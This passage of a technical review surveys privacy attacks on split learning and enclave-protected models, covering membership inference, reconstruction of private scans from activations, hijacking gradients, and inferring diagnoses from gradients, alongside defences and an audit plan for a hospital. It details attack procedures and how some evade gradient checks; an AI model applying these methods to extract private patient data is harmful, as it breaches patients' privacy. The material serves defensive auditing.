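### Keeping private training out of the exposed layers

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to developers training the whole network on private data before deciding which layers to hide. By then, training has changed every layer. Their alternative, TEESlice, divides the network before training. Its backbone is a public pre-trained model whose weights never change. Small added layers, or slices, take the output of one backbone layer and feed into another a little further on. Developers train only the slices on private data and keep all of them in the enclave.

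Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds. Training starts with many slices and gives each one an importance score. The method then repeatedly removes the least important slices and trains the rest further, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

The backbone's heavy arithmetic runs on the phone's ordinary graphics processor, so the enclave must also disguise the activations it sends out. It adds a random mask r to each activation h. The processor applies its layer g, which is linear, and the enclave subtracts the mask's effect:

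g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h)

For a layer that triples its input, an activation of 5 with a mask of 12 goes out as 17 and comes back as 51. The enclave subtracts the tripled mask, 36, and gets 15. It can't remove the mask this way from the output of a non-linear layer, so it runs those layers itself.

The same membership attack scored 50% against TEESlice in all twelve cases, and an average of 5% of the computation ran in the enclave. The models' accuracy barely changed overall, though it fell from 79.9% to 76.8% in the hardest case, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The protected models processed 6 to 47 times as many images per second as models run entirely in an enclave.

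eNNclave, a simpler version of the idea, trains only the last layer on private data and takes the earlier layers unchanged from a public model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its accuracy fell by 34% on average, which suggests that some earlier layers also need to be trained on private data.

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the public weights and trains small added tables of numbers. The paper reports the same protection as hiding the whole model.

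Unlike TEESlice, the three-part split changes the company's blocks with every letter. The hospital could instead keep every trained weight on its own machines and have the company leave blocks 3 to 30 at their public weights. Anyone who later bought or stole the body would then get only what anyone can download. The company could still study the activations that cross the cuts, and the gradients if the head is being trained. The hospital would have to check that an assistant trained this way drafts letters well enough.

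### Disguising the exposed weights

Other developers train the whole network on private data but scramble the exposed weights, and the enclave unscrambles the results. Two papers from 2026 show that this is hard to do both safely and quickly.

In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) attacked schemes that use masks like those in TEESlice but reuse them to save time. Working out the effect of a new random mask takes the enclave about as long as running the layer itself, so these schemes prepare a small set of masks in advance and mix them in random proportions. With ten prepared masks, every mixture lies in the same ten-dimensional space, whatever the proportions. An attacker who collects enough messages can identify that space and cancel the masks. The attack recovered the secrets protecting one layer of Llama 3 8B in about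 six minutes, and it also worked on models with 405 billion parameters. A supplier that offers masking should therefore be able to show that it generates a new random mask for every message.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) addresses the weakness that let attackers defeat ShadowNet. Fine-tuned weights stay similar to the public ones they started from, so an attacker can match the two sets and reverse a simple disguise. MirageNet splits each convolutional filter into a damaged version and several shared pieces, mixes in decoys and shuffles the order. The enclave keeps the short list of numbers needed to put the results back together.

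They measured protection by dividing the accuracy of a thief's copy by the accuracy of a copy made with the whole model hidden. The ratio was 2.60 for unprotected models, 1.95 for ShadowNet and 0.56 for the new method. A ratio below 1 means that the scrambled weights were a worse starting point than a public model. A thief would do better to start from the public model, which would bring the ratio back to 1, so the new method can at best match hiding the whole model.

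*MirageNet* gives the hospital only weak evidence. It reports no membership test and leaves attention blocks, which language models use, for future work. The paper also appears unfinished, because its abstract contains a reminder to replace the headline speed figure with the real value.

### When the server holds only the body

In split learning, a server acting as the attacker may be unable to query the complete model. *Practical Membership Inference Attack Against Collaborative Inference in Industrial IoT* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents the first membership test for this case. In its setup, factory devices run the first layers of a network and send activations to a server that runs the rest.

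The "transfer-inherit" attack replaces the missing head with the early layers of a public pre-trained network. The server joins these to its own layers and fine-tunes the substitute head on auxiliary data until the combined network, called a shadow model, performs the original task. The server can then label the shadow model's outputs by whether each record was in its training data, and use them to train a membership classifier. The server never needs to send a query through the real head.

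The weak point is testing a real patient's record. The server has to run the record through its own combined network, which may respond quite differently from the original, as Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Membership inference attacks against split inference via knowledge transfer*. They base their attack, KTMIA, on the idea that the original model's memory of its training data survives in the server's layers. According to Liu and colleagues' survey of split learning, the server freezes those layers and trains substitute heads around them, both in the model it learns from and in its reconstruction of the target, so that the signs of membership match. Yi and colleagues report better results than earlier attacks on several datasets, even under the worst conditions they tried for a server that can't send queries.

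One result seems to conflict with this. *P3SL* (2025) tested membership inference on a split image classifier and found that accuracy dropped to around 50% when the attacker's imitation model had trained for a different number of passes than the real one. That might hinder a thief who finds the body on a stolen disk, but not the company, which processes every message and can count the passes. *P3SL* also reports accuracy near guessing when the number of passes matched but training included a penalty on large weights, a standard measure against overfitting.

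These attacks rebuild only a missing head, because the server already has the layers that follow it. Under the three-part split, the company would have to rebuild the tail as well, and errors in either substitute would make the recovered data less accurate. But the company has the exact weights that the hospital's head and tail were trained from, which are a better starting point than a generic public network.

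### Auditing the body with rebuilt ends

The auditor's test must therefore include an attacker who rebuilds the private layers. It is not enough to test the body alone and report that no training data was recovered. The auditor can run the full test with the reference models already trained for the membership audit.

1. Take the final body and attach the public head and tail.
2. Freeze the body and fine-tune the two ends on similar letters, for example from another hospital. None of the letters under test can be among them, or the new ends would memorise those letters themselves.
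3. Do the same with the body of each reference model.
4. Run the likelihood-ratio test on the rebuilt models, using the same letters as in the audit of the complete model.

Suppose an attack on the complete model identifies 8% of its training letters at a 0.1% false positive rate. If an attack on the rebuilt model identifies 7% at the same rate, keeping the ends private gives very little protection. If it identifies about 0.1%, which is what chance would produce, this attacker has learned nothing from the body. As a check, the auditor can repeat the test with the public body in place of the fine-tuned one. The public body was never trained on the hospital's letters, so a result above chance would mean that the members and non-members differ in some other way.

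Poor substitute ends can make the body look safer than it is. The auditor should try several substitutes, starting with the public ends exactly as downloaded, and report the result for the one that leaks most. If anyone at the company will have a user account, the auditor should also test a version with substitute ends trained on the assistant's real answers, as Zhang and colleagues' attacker did.

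## Rebuilding inputs from what the first layers send out

Besides the body's weights, the company that ran the training has the head's activations for every record from every pass over the data. *Oops!… They Stole it Again* (2025), a survey of attacks on split learning, cites early findings that these activations keep significant information about the raw records. Researchers have since found several ways to reconstruct records from activations, mostly in experiments on image classifiers that start from random weights. The closest case at the hospital would be a chest-scan classifier that it trains from scratch with the company's help.

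### A head that the server can neither see nor query

If the server knew the head's weights, it could recover an image from its activation h as in model inversion, by adjusting an image x̂ to reduce ‖head(x̂) − h‖². If it could feed its own images through the head, it could train a decoder to turn activations back into images.

It can do neither here, because the hospital chooses every input and keeps the random starting weights private. The head also changes after every training step, so the same scan produces a different activation on each pass.

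An attacker therefore has to build a stand-in for the head. Four methods published between 2021 and 2024 do this with an honest-but-curious server.

### Searching for the image and the head together

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, treated the image and the head's weights as two sets of unknowns. Their server needs no auxiliary data, but it has to know the head's architecture, meaning the type, size and order of its layers. It makes a copy of the head with random weights θ̂ and starts from an arbitrary image x̂. It then alternates between two searches, changing the image while the weights stay fixed and the weights while the image stays fixed:

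x̂ ← the image that minimises ‖f(θ̂, x̂) − h‖² + λ · TV(x̂)

θ̂ ← the weights that minimise ‖f(θ̂, x̂) − h‖²

Here f(θ̂, x̂) is the copied head's activation. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so this term favours smooth pictures over speckled ones.

The method worked best on shallow heads and simple pictures. With a one-layer head, the copied head joined to the server's layers classified 97.45% of new handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98% for the original network. With a six-layer head, accuracy fell to 63.3%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 58.03% with one layer to 18.54% with six, compared with 71% for the original. Recovering one image took between one and five minutes on a personal computer. Untrained heads leaked almost as much as trained ones, so the first messages of a training run are not safe either.

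This method is weak because many combinations of image and head give the same activation. If the head only multiplied a pixel by a weight, an activation of 6 could come from a pixel of 3 and a weight of 2, or the other way round. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, tried the method on ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, with at least four of its nine blocks in the head. The recovered images were unrecognisable at every depth tested, and each batch of 128 took between 70 minutes and nearly two hours.

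### Training an imitation head against the server's own layers

Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, used a clue that the server already has. Its own layers have learned to work with the real head's activations, so a new head that works well with those layers probably produces similar activations. In the two-part split, the server takes a small set of labelled auxiliary images and trains an imitation head to minimise

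L(server(imitation(x′)), y′)

Here x′ is an auxiliary image, y′ is its label, and the server's own layers stay fixed during this update. The server repeats the update after every step of the real training, so the imitation follows the real head as it changes.

This works well with only a few images. Gao and Zhang gave the server ten images of handwritten digits, one for each digit. A network trained on those ten alone was 51.33% accurate. An imitation head trained against the server layers after they had finished training reached 83.05%, and one trained alongside the real head reached 90.7%.

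The server then runs its auxiliary images through the imitation head and trains a decoder to reconstruct the images from the resulting activations. It applies this decoder to the hospital's real activations, then adjusts each recovered image until the imitation head's output is close to the real activation.

Under the three-part split, the server also trains an imitation tail. It holds the body's output for each private image, so it can pass that output through the imitation tail to predict the label. On CIFAR-10, 93.23% of the predictions were correct with 250 auxiliary images per class, but 19.29% were with ten. Gao and Zhang took these auxiliary images from the private training set, which a real server couldn't do.

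In another test, they removed every deer from the auxiliary images, and the server could still recover private pictures of deer. A company with no scans of a rare disease might therefore still recover such a scan from the hospital's activations.

### Matching whole sets of activations

FORA, the method in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), doesn't use the server's layers or any labels. It compares two large sets of activations, the real ones and those that a substitute head produces from auxiliary images, and trains the substitute until the sets look alike. It measures likeness in two ways:

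- A discriminator, which is a network that the server trains to tell the two sets apart. The substitute head learns to fool it.
- The maximum mean discrepancy. The server calculates many features of each activation, averages them over each set, and measures the distance between the two averages.

The server then trains a decoder on the substitute head and applies it to activations saved from the end of training.

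Matching sets of activations doesn't guarantee that each image matches its own activation. For example, a head that first flipped every photograph left to right would produce much the same set. In practice, FORA often worked, though it failed completely at the deepest of four cuts. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, its recovered CIFAR-10 images scored 0.926 at the shallowest cut, then 0.830, 0.622 and 0.030 as the cuts got deeper. UnSplit never scored above 0.171 in the same tests.

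*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* argues that a private tail doesn't affect FORA because the method uses only the head's output. The reasoning is sound, but the paper doesn't report testing it.

### SDAR: imitating both private ends

Zhu and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence. They found that an imitation head trained only against the server's layers overfits its auxiliary images. It learns to classify them, but its activations differ from the real head's, so a decoder trained on it fails on the real head's activations. Their method, SDAR, adds discriminators to correct this.

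For the three-part split, the server trains five extra networks: an imitation head H, an imitation tail T, a decoder D, and two discriminators, d₁ and d₂, each of which outputs a score between 0 and 1. At every step, the server processes the hospital's batch honestly, then draws a batch of auxiliary images x′ and updates the extra networks while keeping the body B fixed.

1. The imitation head and tail learn to classify the auxiliary images, and the head also learns to fool d₁. They minimise L(T(B(H(x′))), ỹ′) − λ₁ log d₁(H(x′)), where ỹ′ is a partly scrambled label.
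2. The first discriminator learns to score real activations h near 1 and imitation ones near 0. It minimises −log d₁(h) − log(1 − d₁(H(x′))).
3. The decoder learns to rebuild auxiliary images, and to turn real activations into pictures that fool d₂. It minimises ‖x′ − D(H(x′))‖² − λ₂ log d₂(D(h)).
4. The second discriminator learns to tell auxiliary images from pictures decoded from private activations. It minimises −log d₂(x′) − log(1 − d₂(D(h))).

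In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the weights λ₁ and λ₂ were 0.02 and 0.00001, so fooling the discriminators had little weight compared with the main tasks. The server takes D(h) as the private image and T(B(h)) as its label.

Scrambling the labels keeps the imitation tail from memorising the auxiliary set. For each auxiliary image, the server replaces the label with a random one with probability 0.2. With ten classes, a random label is right one time in ten, so about 18% of the labels end up wrong. A tail trained on so many wrong labels has to rely on patterns that hold across many images. Without this step, accuracy on the private labels dropped sharply, in the worst case to near zero, and the recovered images got worse.

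Zhu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into a private set and an auxiliary set of equal size, with no images in common. In the three-part version, the hospital's tail was only the final averaging step and the output layer. The errors below are mean squared errors, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

| Blocks in the head, out of nine | SDAR, two-part split | SDAR, private tail | PCAT, private tail | Labels SDAR got right | Labels PCAT got right |
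|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0084 | 0.0085 | 0.0387 | 98.6% | 88.7% |
| 5 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 | 0.0665 | 98.5% | 58.1% |
| 6 | 0.0140 | 0.0138 | 0.0791 | 98.2% | 21.3% |
| 7 | 0.0212 | 0.0247 | 0.0947 | 98.7% | 15.5% |

The private tail gave the images almost no protection against SDAR. It made PCAT much less effective, although Zhu and colleagues wrote their own version of PCAT because its code wasn't public. PCAT did far better in Gao and Zhang's tests, where the heads were shallower and wider and the auxiliary images often came from the private set.

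Most of SDAR's advantage comes from the first discriminator. In the two-part split with seven blocks in the head, removing the first discriminator raised the error from 0.021 to 0.058, while removing the second raised the error only to 0.023.

In a three-part split, the server doesn't receive the labels directly, and Liu and colleagues write in their survey of split learning for language models that the split therefore "inherently enhances privacy". SDAR shows that the server may still be able to infer the labels, though its accuracy depends heavily on the number of classes. With seven blocks in the head, label accuracy was 74% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 37% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. The images remained recoverable on both, with errors of 0.023 and 0.035.

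Ordinary classification doesn't fully explain the 98% on CIFAR-10, since a ResNet-20 usually gets about 91% of new CIFAR-10 images right. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to information about the private images that was stored in the body during training. For many scans the label adds little anyway, because a doctor can make the diagnosis from the recovered picture.

### What these errors look like

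With a mean squared error of 0.021, a typical pixel is off by √0.021, or about 15% of the range from black to white. With an error of 0.0084, it is off by about 9%. Zhu and colleagues describe the recovered images as nearly perfect at the shallower cuts and visibly good at seven blocks, though the examples they print are the best of five runs.

Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a plain grey square would score about 0.064 against an average image. UnSplit scored 0.066 to 0.068 in these tests, no better than the grey picture from which Zhu and colleagues started its search. PCAT's score of 0.057 at seven blocks in the two-part split is only slightly better than the grey square's.

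The average can hide details that matter to a patient. If a tumour covers 1% of a scan and the recovered image gets every pixel of it wrong by half the range, that adds only 0.0025 to the mean squared error. A picture with the wrong contrast may have a high error and still show the tumour clearly. A hospital that tests for this leak should have a radiologist compare the recovered scans with the originals, and report how many diagnoses the radiologist could still make from the recovered ones.

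### Depth, width and what the server knows

Recovery gets harder as the hospital keeps more layers, because later activations carry less detail about individual pixels. But even at the deepest of the four cuts in the table, after the seventh block, the standard ResNet-20 design outputs 4,096 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image, more than the 3,072 in the image itself.

Zhu and colleagues doubled and halved the number of filters in each layer and found that wider heads, those with more filters, leaked more, though the effect was weaker on CIFAR-10 than on other datasets. Many people had assumed that wider heads were safer because they are more complex. The number of values that cross the cut helps to explain the result. Doubling the filters sends out 8,192 values for each CIFAR-10 image, while halving them sends out 2,048, which is fewer than the image itself contains.

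Adding layers to the head did not stop SDAR. In the most extreme test, the client ran every convolutional layer and left the server with just 650 weights, yet SDAR's error was still falling when training ended. With that split, the client does nearly all the computing, so it has little reason to use a server.

Zhu and colleagues also made the attack harder in other ways, and reported results for the two-part split with seven blocks in the head. They say the same patterns hold with a private tail, but they don't give separate figures for it.

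| Change | Dataset | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary set a twentieth the size of the private set, instead of equal | CIFAR-10 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Server doesn't know the head's architecture | CIFAR-10 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Network has no skip connections | CIFAR-10 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| Ten of 100 classes missing from the auxiliary set | CIFAR-100 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Ten clients, each with different classes | Tiny ImageNet | 0.030 | 0.042 |

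None of these changes brings the error close to that of a grey square. Hiding the head's architecture, which prevents UnSplit from running, affects SDAR the least.

SDAR needs auxiliary images labeled with classes that the hospital's network is learning, whereas FORA needs only pictures of the same general type. With no animals among its auxiliary images, FORA still scored 0.768 for structural similarity on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.830 when it had both animals and vehicles.

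### A server that makes the head easy to read

FORA changes a substitute until it resembles the real head. The feature-space hijacking attack of Pasquini and colleagues instead uses false gradients to change the real head.

The malicious server trains three networks at once. A pilot network turns auxiliary images into activations, and an inverse network turns those activations back into images. The server trains this pair to minimise the distance between each reconstructed image and the auxiliary image it came from. The third network, a discriminator, learns to distinguish the pilot's activations from those the hospital sends.

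Whenever the hospital expects a gradient for its head, the server sends one from the discriminator instead. This gradient updates the head's weights to make its activations more like the pilot's. After enough steps, the inverse network can reconstruct images from the hospital's activations too. The attack requires no labels for the auxiliary images and no knowledge of the task. The server can also use the hijacked activations to infer only a chosen attribute, such as a patient's sex.

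Hijacking interferes with the hospital's own training, so the hospital may notice it. When Zhu and colleagues ran both attacks, the loss on the original task fell much more slowly under hijacking than under SDAR. The hospital could see this under the three-part split, because it calculates the loss itself. But training can also be slow for reasons other than an attack, and researchers have proposed more specific checks.

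SplitGuard, from the three researchers who developed UnSplit, has the client occasionally train on deliberately wrong labels. An honest server's gradients for those batches should differ clearly from its usual ones, while a hijacker's should look much the same because they don't depend on the labels.

The Gradients Scrutinizer detects hijacking without using wrong labels. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* explains that an honest server's gradients are more alike for two images with the same label than for two with different labels. The client compares the gradients within each batch, combines several measures of this difference into a score, and stops training if the score falls below a threshold. The check can't start immediately, because even an honest server's gradients don't show this pattern when the classifier has barely begun to learn. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, the check began at the 450th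 step and caught the hijacking, leaving the server with only poor reconstructions.

The most effective way to evade these checks is to send correct gradients. FORA and SDAR both do this at every step, so no check on the gradients can detect them. FORA's images were almost as good as the hijacker's in the same test, and SDAR's were only slightly worse than a hijacker's in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. A hospital should still run such a check because it removes hijacking, the attack that needs the least knowledge of the task, but a clean result doesn't rule out other attacks.

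Both checks also rely on a classifier having few labels. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so the checks would need redesigning for the letter-writing assistant.

### From small photographs to hospital scans

The images in these experiments were between 28 and 96 pixels wide, while a chest X-ray is often more than 2,000. A larger scan has more detail to recover, but the head also sends out more numbers about it, so it isn't clear whether larger scans would be easier or harder to reconstruct. The networks were also small, and *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* lists the lack of tests on larger models and datasets as a limitation of both its own work and earlier work.

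Similar auxiliary data may matter more. SDAR's auxiliary images came from the same collection as the private ones, while FORA's came from a different collection. Using a different collection hardly changed structural similarity for CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles (0.830 instead of 0.832), but for faces it lowered it from 0.777 to 0.476, perhaps because pictures in different face collections are cropped and aligned differently. Scans from different hospitals could differ in similar ways, because each hospital has its own machines and settings. A company that works for several hospitals with the same equipment would have much better auxiliary data.

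The researchers also had an advantage in tuning SDAR. For the three-part split, they tried several values of λ₁ and of the flipping probability and kept the combination that worked best. Someone running a real server has no originals to compare with, so they would have to run the attack several times on saved messages and judge the pictures by eye. That should be easy with photographs of cars, but harder with scans, where a convincing picture could show the wrong patient's anatomy.

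Most of the tests used a single client, which matches the hospital's situation. Recovery was slightly harder when several clients had different data, but the hospital doesn't have that small protection.

The hospital can measure its own exposure without the company's help, because it has the head and the original scans. Its auditor should save copies of the head at several points in training. For each copy, the auditor should train a decoder on scans from patients outside the training set. These decoders should usually recover more than one trained on an imitation of the head, which is all a server could use. The auditor can then run FORA, which needs only the activations and some auxiliary scans, to see how much of that detail an attacker could recover without the head.

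## Reading labels from the gradients of the last layers

SDAR recovered private labels by imitating the hospital's first and last layers. A company that wants only the labels can often get them more easily from ∂L/∂z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the body's output z, which the hospital sends it in every training step. The hospital has to use the label to calculate this gradient, and the company needs the gradient to train the body.

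Most of the research concerns a related arrangement, in which one party holds the records and the first layers, and another holds the labels and the last layers. For example, an advertising platform knows who clicked on an advert, but only the shop knows who then bought something. The attacker in this arrangement is the party with the records. The hospital's server doesn't have the records, but it receives the same kind of gradient as that attacker.

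### How the label enters the gradient

Suppose the hospital's chest-scan classifier gives each class i a score sᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If the correct class is c, the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

L = −log p_c = −s_c + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Raising sᵢ slightly changes the second term at the rate pᵢ. It changes the first term only if i is the correct class, at the rate −1. Therefore

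∂L/∂sᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the model gives "normal" 0.7, "pneumonia" 0.2 and "tumour" 0.1, and the patient has pneumonia, the gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The only negative number marks the diagnosis.

In *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues tested systems that send out these numbers and recovered every training label in all six datasets. The hospital's tail must therefore contain at least one layer of weights.

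With a one-layer tail, the scores are s = Wz, leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the result. The gradient at the cut is then

∂L/∂z = Wᵀ(p − y) = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) wᵢ

where wᵢ is the row of weights for class i. The server doesn't know W, so it can't look for the negative number. But every record in a batch goes through the same W, so two records with the same label and similar predictions produce similar gradients.

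### Length and direction

A yes-or-no diagnosis needs only one score and one row of weights, so the gradient becomes (p − y)w. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and the model, early in training, predicts 0.01 for everyone. Its error is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 for a patient with the disease and 0.01 for a patient without it. The first gradient is therefore 99 times as long as the second and points the opposite way. Among 10,000 scans, the server would receive 100 long gradients and 9,900 short ones.

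Li, Sun and colleagues turned each of these differences into an attack in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (2021). Their norm attack ranks records by gradient length. In a deeper tail, w varies from record to record, but they found that the length of w was similar for both classes, so the difference in gradient length between the classes still came mostly from the error.

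Rare diseases make this attack easier, but it also works whenever the model is less sure about positive records than about negative ones. In one example, half of all records are positive, and a tenth of the negative records look just like positives while the rest are easy to recognise. The best possible model gives every positive-looking record a probability of 10/11, so each positive has an error of 1/11 and 90% of the negatives have no error. Ranking records by gradient length would then score an AUROC of 0.90.

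The direction attack uses the cosine similarity between two gradients, which is positive when they point in roughly the same direction and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. An attacker who knows the gradient of one record labeled positive can compare all the others with it. Without a known gradient, the attacker can still check whether a record's gradient has a positive similarity with more than half of the others. If it does, the record belongs to the more common class, which for most diseases is the healthy one.

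Li and colleagues tested both attacks on two advertising datasets and on skin images from ISIC, a melanoma collection. From ISIC, they used all 584 positive images and nine times as many negatives. The tail had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and the output, yet both attacks had an AUROC of about 1 throughout training.

### Grouping gradients when there are many classes

With more than two classes, the server can group the gradients by similarity. In *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, Liu and Lyu (2022) scaled every gradient to the same length and ran k-means, which groups nearby points into a chosen number of clusters. One labelled record per class was enough to match the clusters to their classes. They say the attack also covers the three-part split, with the server as attacker.

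When the tail was a single layer, the attack recovered every training label on all six datasets, including CIFAR-100 and 13,473 images of tissue that might contain cancer. For the tissue images, the attacker needed two labelled examples.

Kariyappa and Qureshi, in *ExPLoit*, replayed the training instead. Their attacker saves each activation z and the gradient that came back for it, then invents a substitute tail and a guessed label for every record. It adjusts both to minimise the average of

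‖∂L/∂z − ∂L′/∂z‖ + β₁ · H(y′, p′)/H(P) + β₂ · KL(P ‖ P′)

The first term measures how far the substitute's gradients are from the real ones. The second term is the cross-entropy between the guessed label y′ and the substitute's prediction p′, which favours definite guesses that agree with the predictions. Dividing it by H(P), a measure of how mixed the real classes are, keeps it on a similar scale across datasets. The third term penalises guesses whose overall mix of classes, P′, differs from the mix P that the attacker expects, perhaps from published disease rates.

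With a tail of two fully connected layers, the attack recovered over 99% of the labels on an advertising dataset after five passes over the data. After ten passes, it recovered over 99% on CIFAR-10 and a clothing dataset, 94.4% on CIFAR-100 and 80.6% on Tiny ImageNet. Removing the extra terms made little difference on CIFAR-10 but reduced the CIFAR-100 figure to 20.4%. These scores measure whether the attack groups records correctly. To match each group to its label, an attacker still needs one labelled record per class, or classes of recognisably different sizes.

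### Completing the model with a few labelled records

Fu and colleagues' main attack hardly uses the gradients. Training makes the early layers produce similar activations for records with the same label, so a small new tail can learn to distinguish the classes from very few examples. The attacker attaches a tail with random weights to its own trained layers, then trains the combination on a few labelled records and many unlabelled ones, using the model's own predictions as provisional labels for the unlabelled records.

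In these tests, two parties each held half of every record, so the attacker worked from half an image or half a text. The last column shows how well the model they had trained together did:

| Dataset | Labelled records used | Training labels recovered | Accuracy on new records | Joint model on new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 80.2% | 63.0% | 82.8% |
| CINIC-10 (a larger image set) | 40 | 72.1% | 54.4% | 73.7% |
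| CIFAR-100 (correct class in top five) | 400 | 62.7% | 43.2% | 75.1% |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 100 | 63.4% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| Criteo (advertising) | 100 | 68.3% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Breast tissue (F1 score, where 1 is perfect) | 70 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Most of the label recovery depended on the trained layers. When Fu and colleagues started from random layers instead and used the same 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images, they recovered only 17.0% of the training labels.

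An attacker can also group the activations directly, without using a new tail. With one labelled record per class and activations from just before the last layer, Liu and Lyu identified 85.0% of new cancer images correctly, but only 26.0% of new CIFAR-100 images.

Both methods work on records that were never in the training set. If the company still runs the body when doctors use the classifier, it can infer new patients' diagnoses even though it no longer receives gradients.

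Unlike Fu and colleagues' attacker, the company can't run its own labelled scans through the hospital's head, so it has no matching activations. It would need either a user account, to submit scans with known diagnoses, or an imitation head, as in SDAR.

A recovered diagnosis also has no name attached. In the advertising example, the two parties match their customer lists before training, so the attacker knows whose label it has found. The hospital doesn't need to send identifiers, but it should check that its software doesn't send them by accident. If the server can also rebuild the scan, it may still be able to link the diagnosis to a person.

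### What makes the attacks weaker

A deeper tail protects labels most when there are many classes. Moving three more groups of layers into the tail lowered ExPLoit's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 94.4% to 65.7%. Part of the drop came from using a substitute tail with a different design from the real one, and Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that an attacker could try several designs. A company that knows which public model the hospital started from wouldn't have to guess the design. The label attack in *UnSplit*, which matches gradients without ExPLoit's extra terms, works only on one-layer tails. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests on CIFAR-10, it scored 11.0%, about the same as random guessing.

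Liu and Lyu tested the most extreme case, in which the attacker sees only the gradient just after the first layer. Clustering still recovered 96.4% of the cancer labels, so distance from the output offers little protection for a yes-or-no diagnosis. It also recovered 74.5% of the CIFAR-10 labels. On CIFAR-100 it recovered 22.1%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

An attacker can still cluster gradients by direction when the classes are balanced, but it is harder to tell which label a group has from its size. Balanced classes also remove the difference in gradient length if the model is equally sure about both classes.

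Averaging the gradients of a large batch would hide individual labels, but the hospital can't do this in ordinary split learning. As Li and colleagues explain, each gradient belongs to a different record's activation, and the other party needs them separately to update its layers correctly. The hospital therefore sends one gradient per record, however large the batch. Encryption can limit the attacker to the batch average of its own weight gradients, but researchers have trained a network to recover labels from those averages too.

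Labels can leak at any stage of training. Gradients shrink as the model becomes confident, and clustering became less reliable in later passes on two of Liu and Lyu's datasets. But ExPLoit improved, from 30.7% on CIFAR-100 after one pass to 94.4% after ten, because the real tail was changing more slowly. An attacker who saves every message can use whichever pass suits the method.

The hospital can measure this leak itself, because it has both the labels and the gradients. Before it sends any gradients from real patients, its auditor should do a trial run of the training with public scans, compute the AUROC for gradient length and direction, and run the clustering attack. The labels for the letter-writing assistant are the text itself, so the same leak would reveal words instead of diagnoses.

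### Adding noise to the gradients

The simplest defence is to add random noise to each gradient before sending it. This also makes the model less accurate, by an amount that varies greatly between datasets. On the clothing images, Kariyappa and Qureshi cut ExPLoit's accuracy by 51.8% while the model's accuracy fell by 2.26%. On CIFAR-10, cutting the attack's accuracy by 79% reduced the model's accuracy by 38%.

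Plain noise is inefficient because it spreads over every direction, while the label mainly affects one. Each gradient in the skin-image test had 1,600 numbers. Li and colleagues added noise with over 20 times the power of the longest gradient in the batch, but the direction attack's AUROC stayed above 0.9. At 20 times the power, the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of about 11% of the longest gradient's length.

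Li and colleagues therefore tried more targeted noise. One method, max_norm, adds noise along each gradient's line until every gradient is, on average, as long as the longest in the batch. In the 1% example, this would reverse the direction of about half of the negative gradients. But the positive gradients are already the longest, so they would be sent unchanged, and an attacker could look for gradients of exactly that length. Li and colleagues warn that unknown attacks might break this method.

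Marvell, their main defence, chooses different noise for positive and negative records to make the two sets of gradients overlap as much as possible for a given amount of noise. If ε measures the remaining difference between the sets (the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences), no attack that scores single gradients can have an AUROC above

½ + √ε/2 − ε/8

for ε below 4. With ε = 0.04, the limit is 0.595. Marvell estimates ε by assuming that each class's gradients follow a bell curve, so the limit is only as good as that assumption. On the skin images, its strongest setting brought both attacks close to 0.5, and it almost always preserved more of the model's performance than plain noise did for the same protection. It handles only two classes.

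*Training on Fake Labels* (2024) describes a different approach, in which the label holder trains on a larger set of invented classes and translates the predictions back to the real ones. On Avazu, an advertising dataset, this lowered the AUROC of four attacks by about 0.45, enough to bring a perfect attack close to random guessing.

Differential privacy can offer a formal guarantee for labels. *Differentially Private Label Protection in Split Learning* (Yang, 2022) does this by adding noise to the gradients. The hospital can instead alter the labels before training. With K classes, it keeps each true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), where ε is the privacy setting, and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with ε = 1, it would keep 73% of the labels. The gradients would then reveal at most the altered label, but a model that has learned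 to recognize the disease may still reveal the true one.

### Making the activations harder to learn from

Model completion is harder to stop because it uses what the layers have learned. When Fu and colleagues sent only the largest tenth of the gradient values on the breast-tissue data, the attacker's F1 score and the model's own both fell by about 0.30. Rounding the gradients worked better on CIFAR-10, but reducing the attacker's accuracy to about 25% still lowered the model's accuracy from 81% to around 60%. *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) also found that existing defences could stop most label inference attacks, but not model completion.

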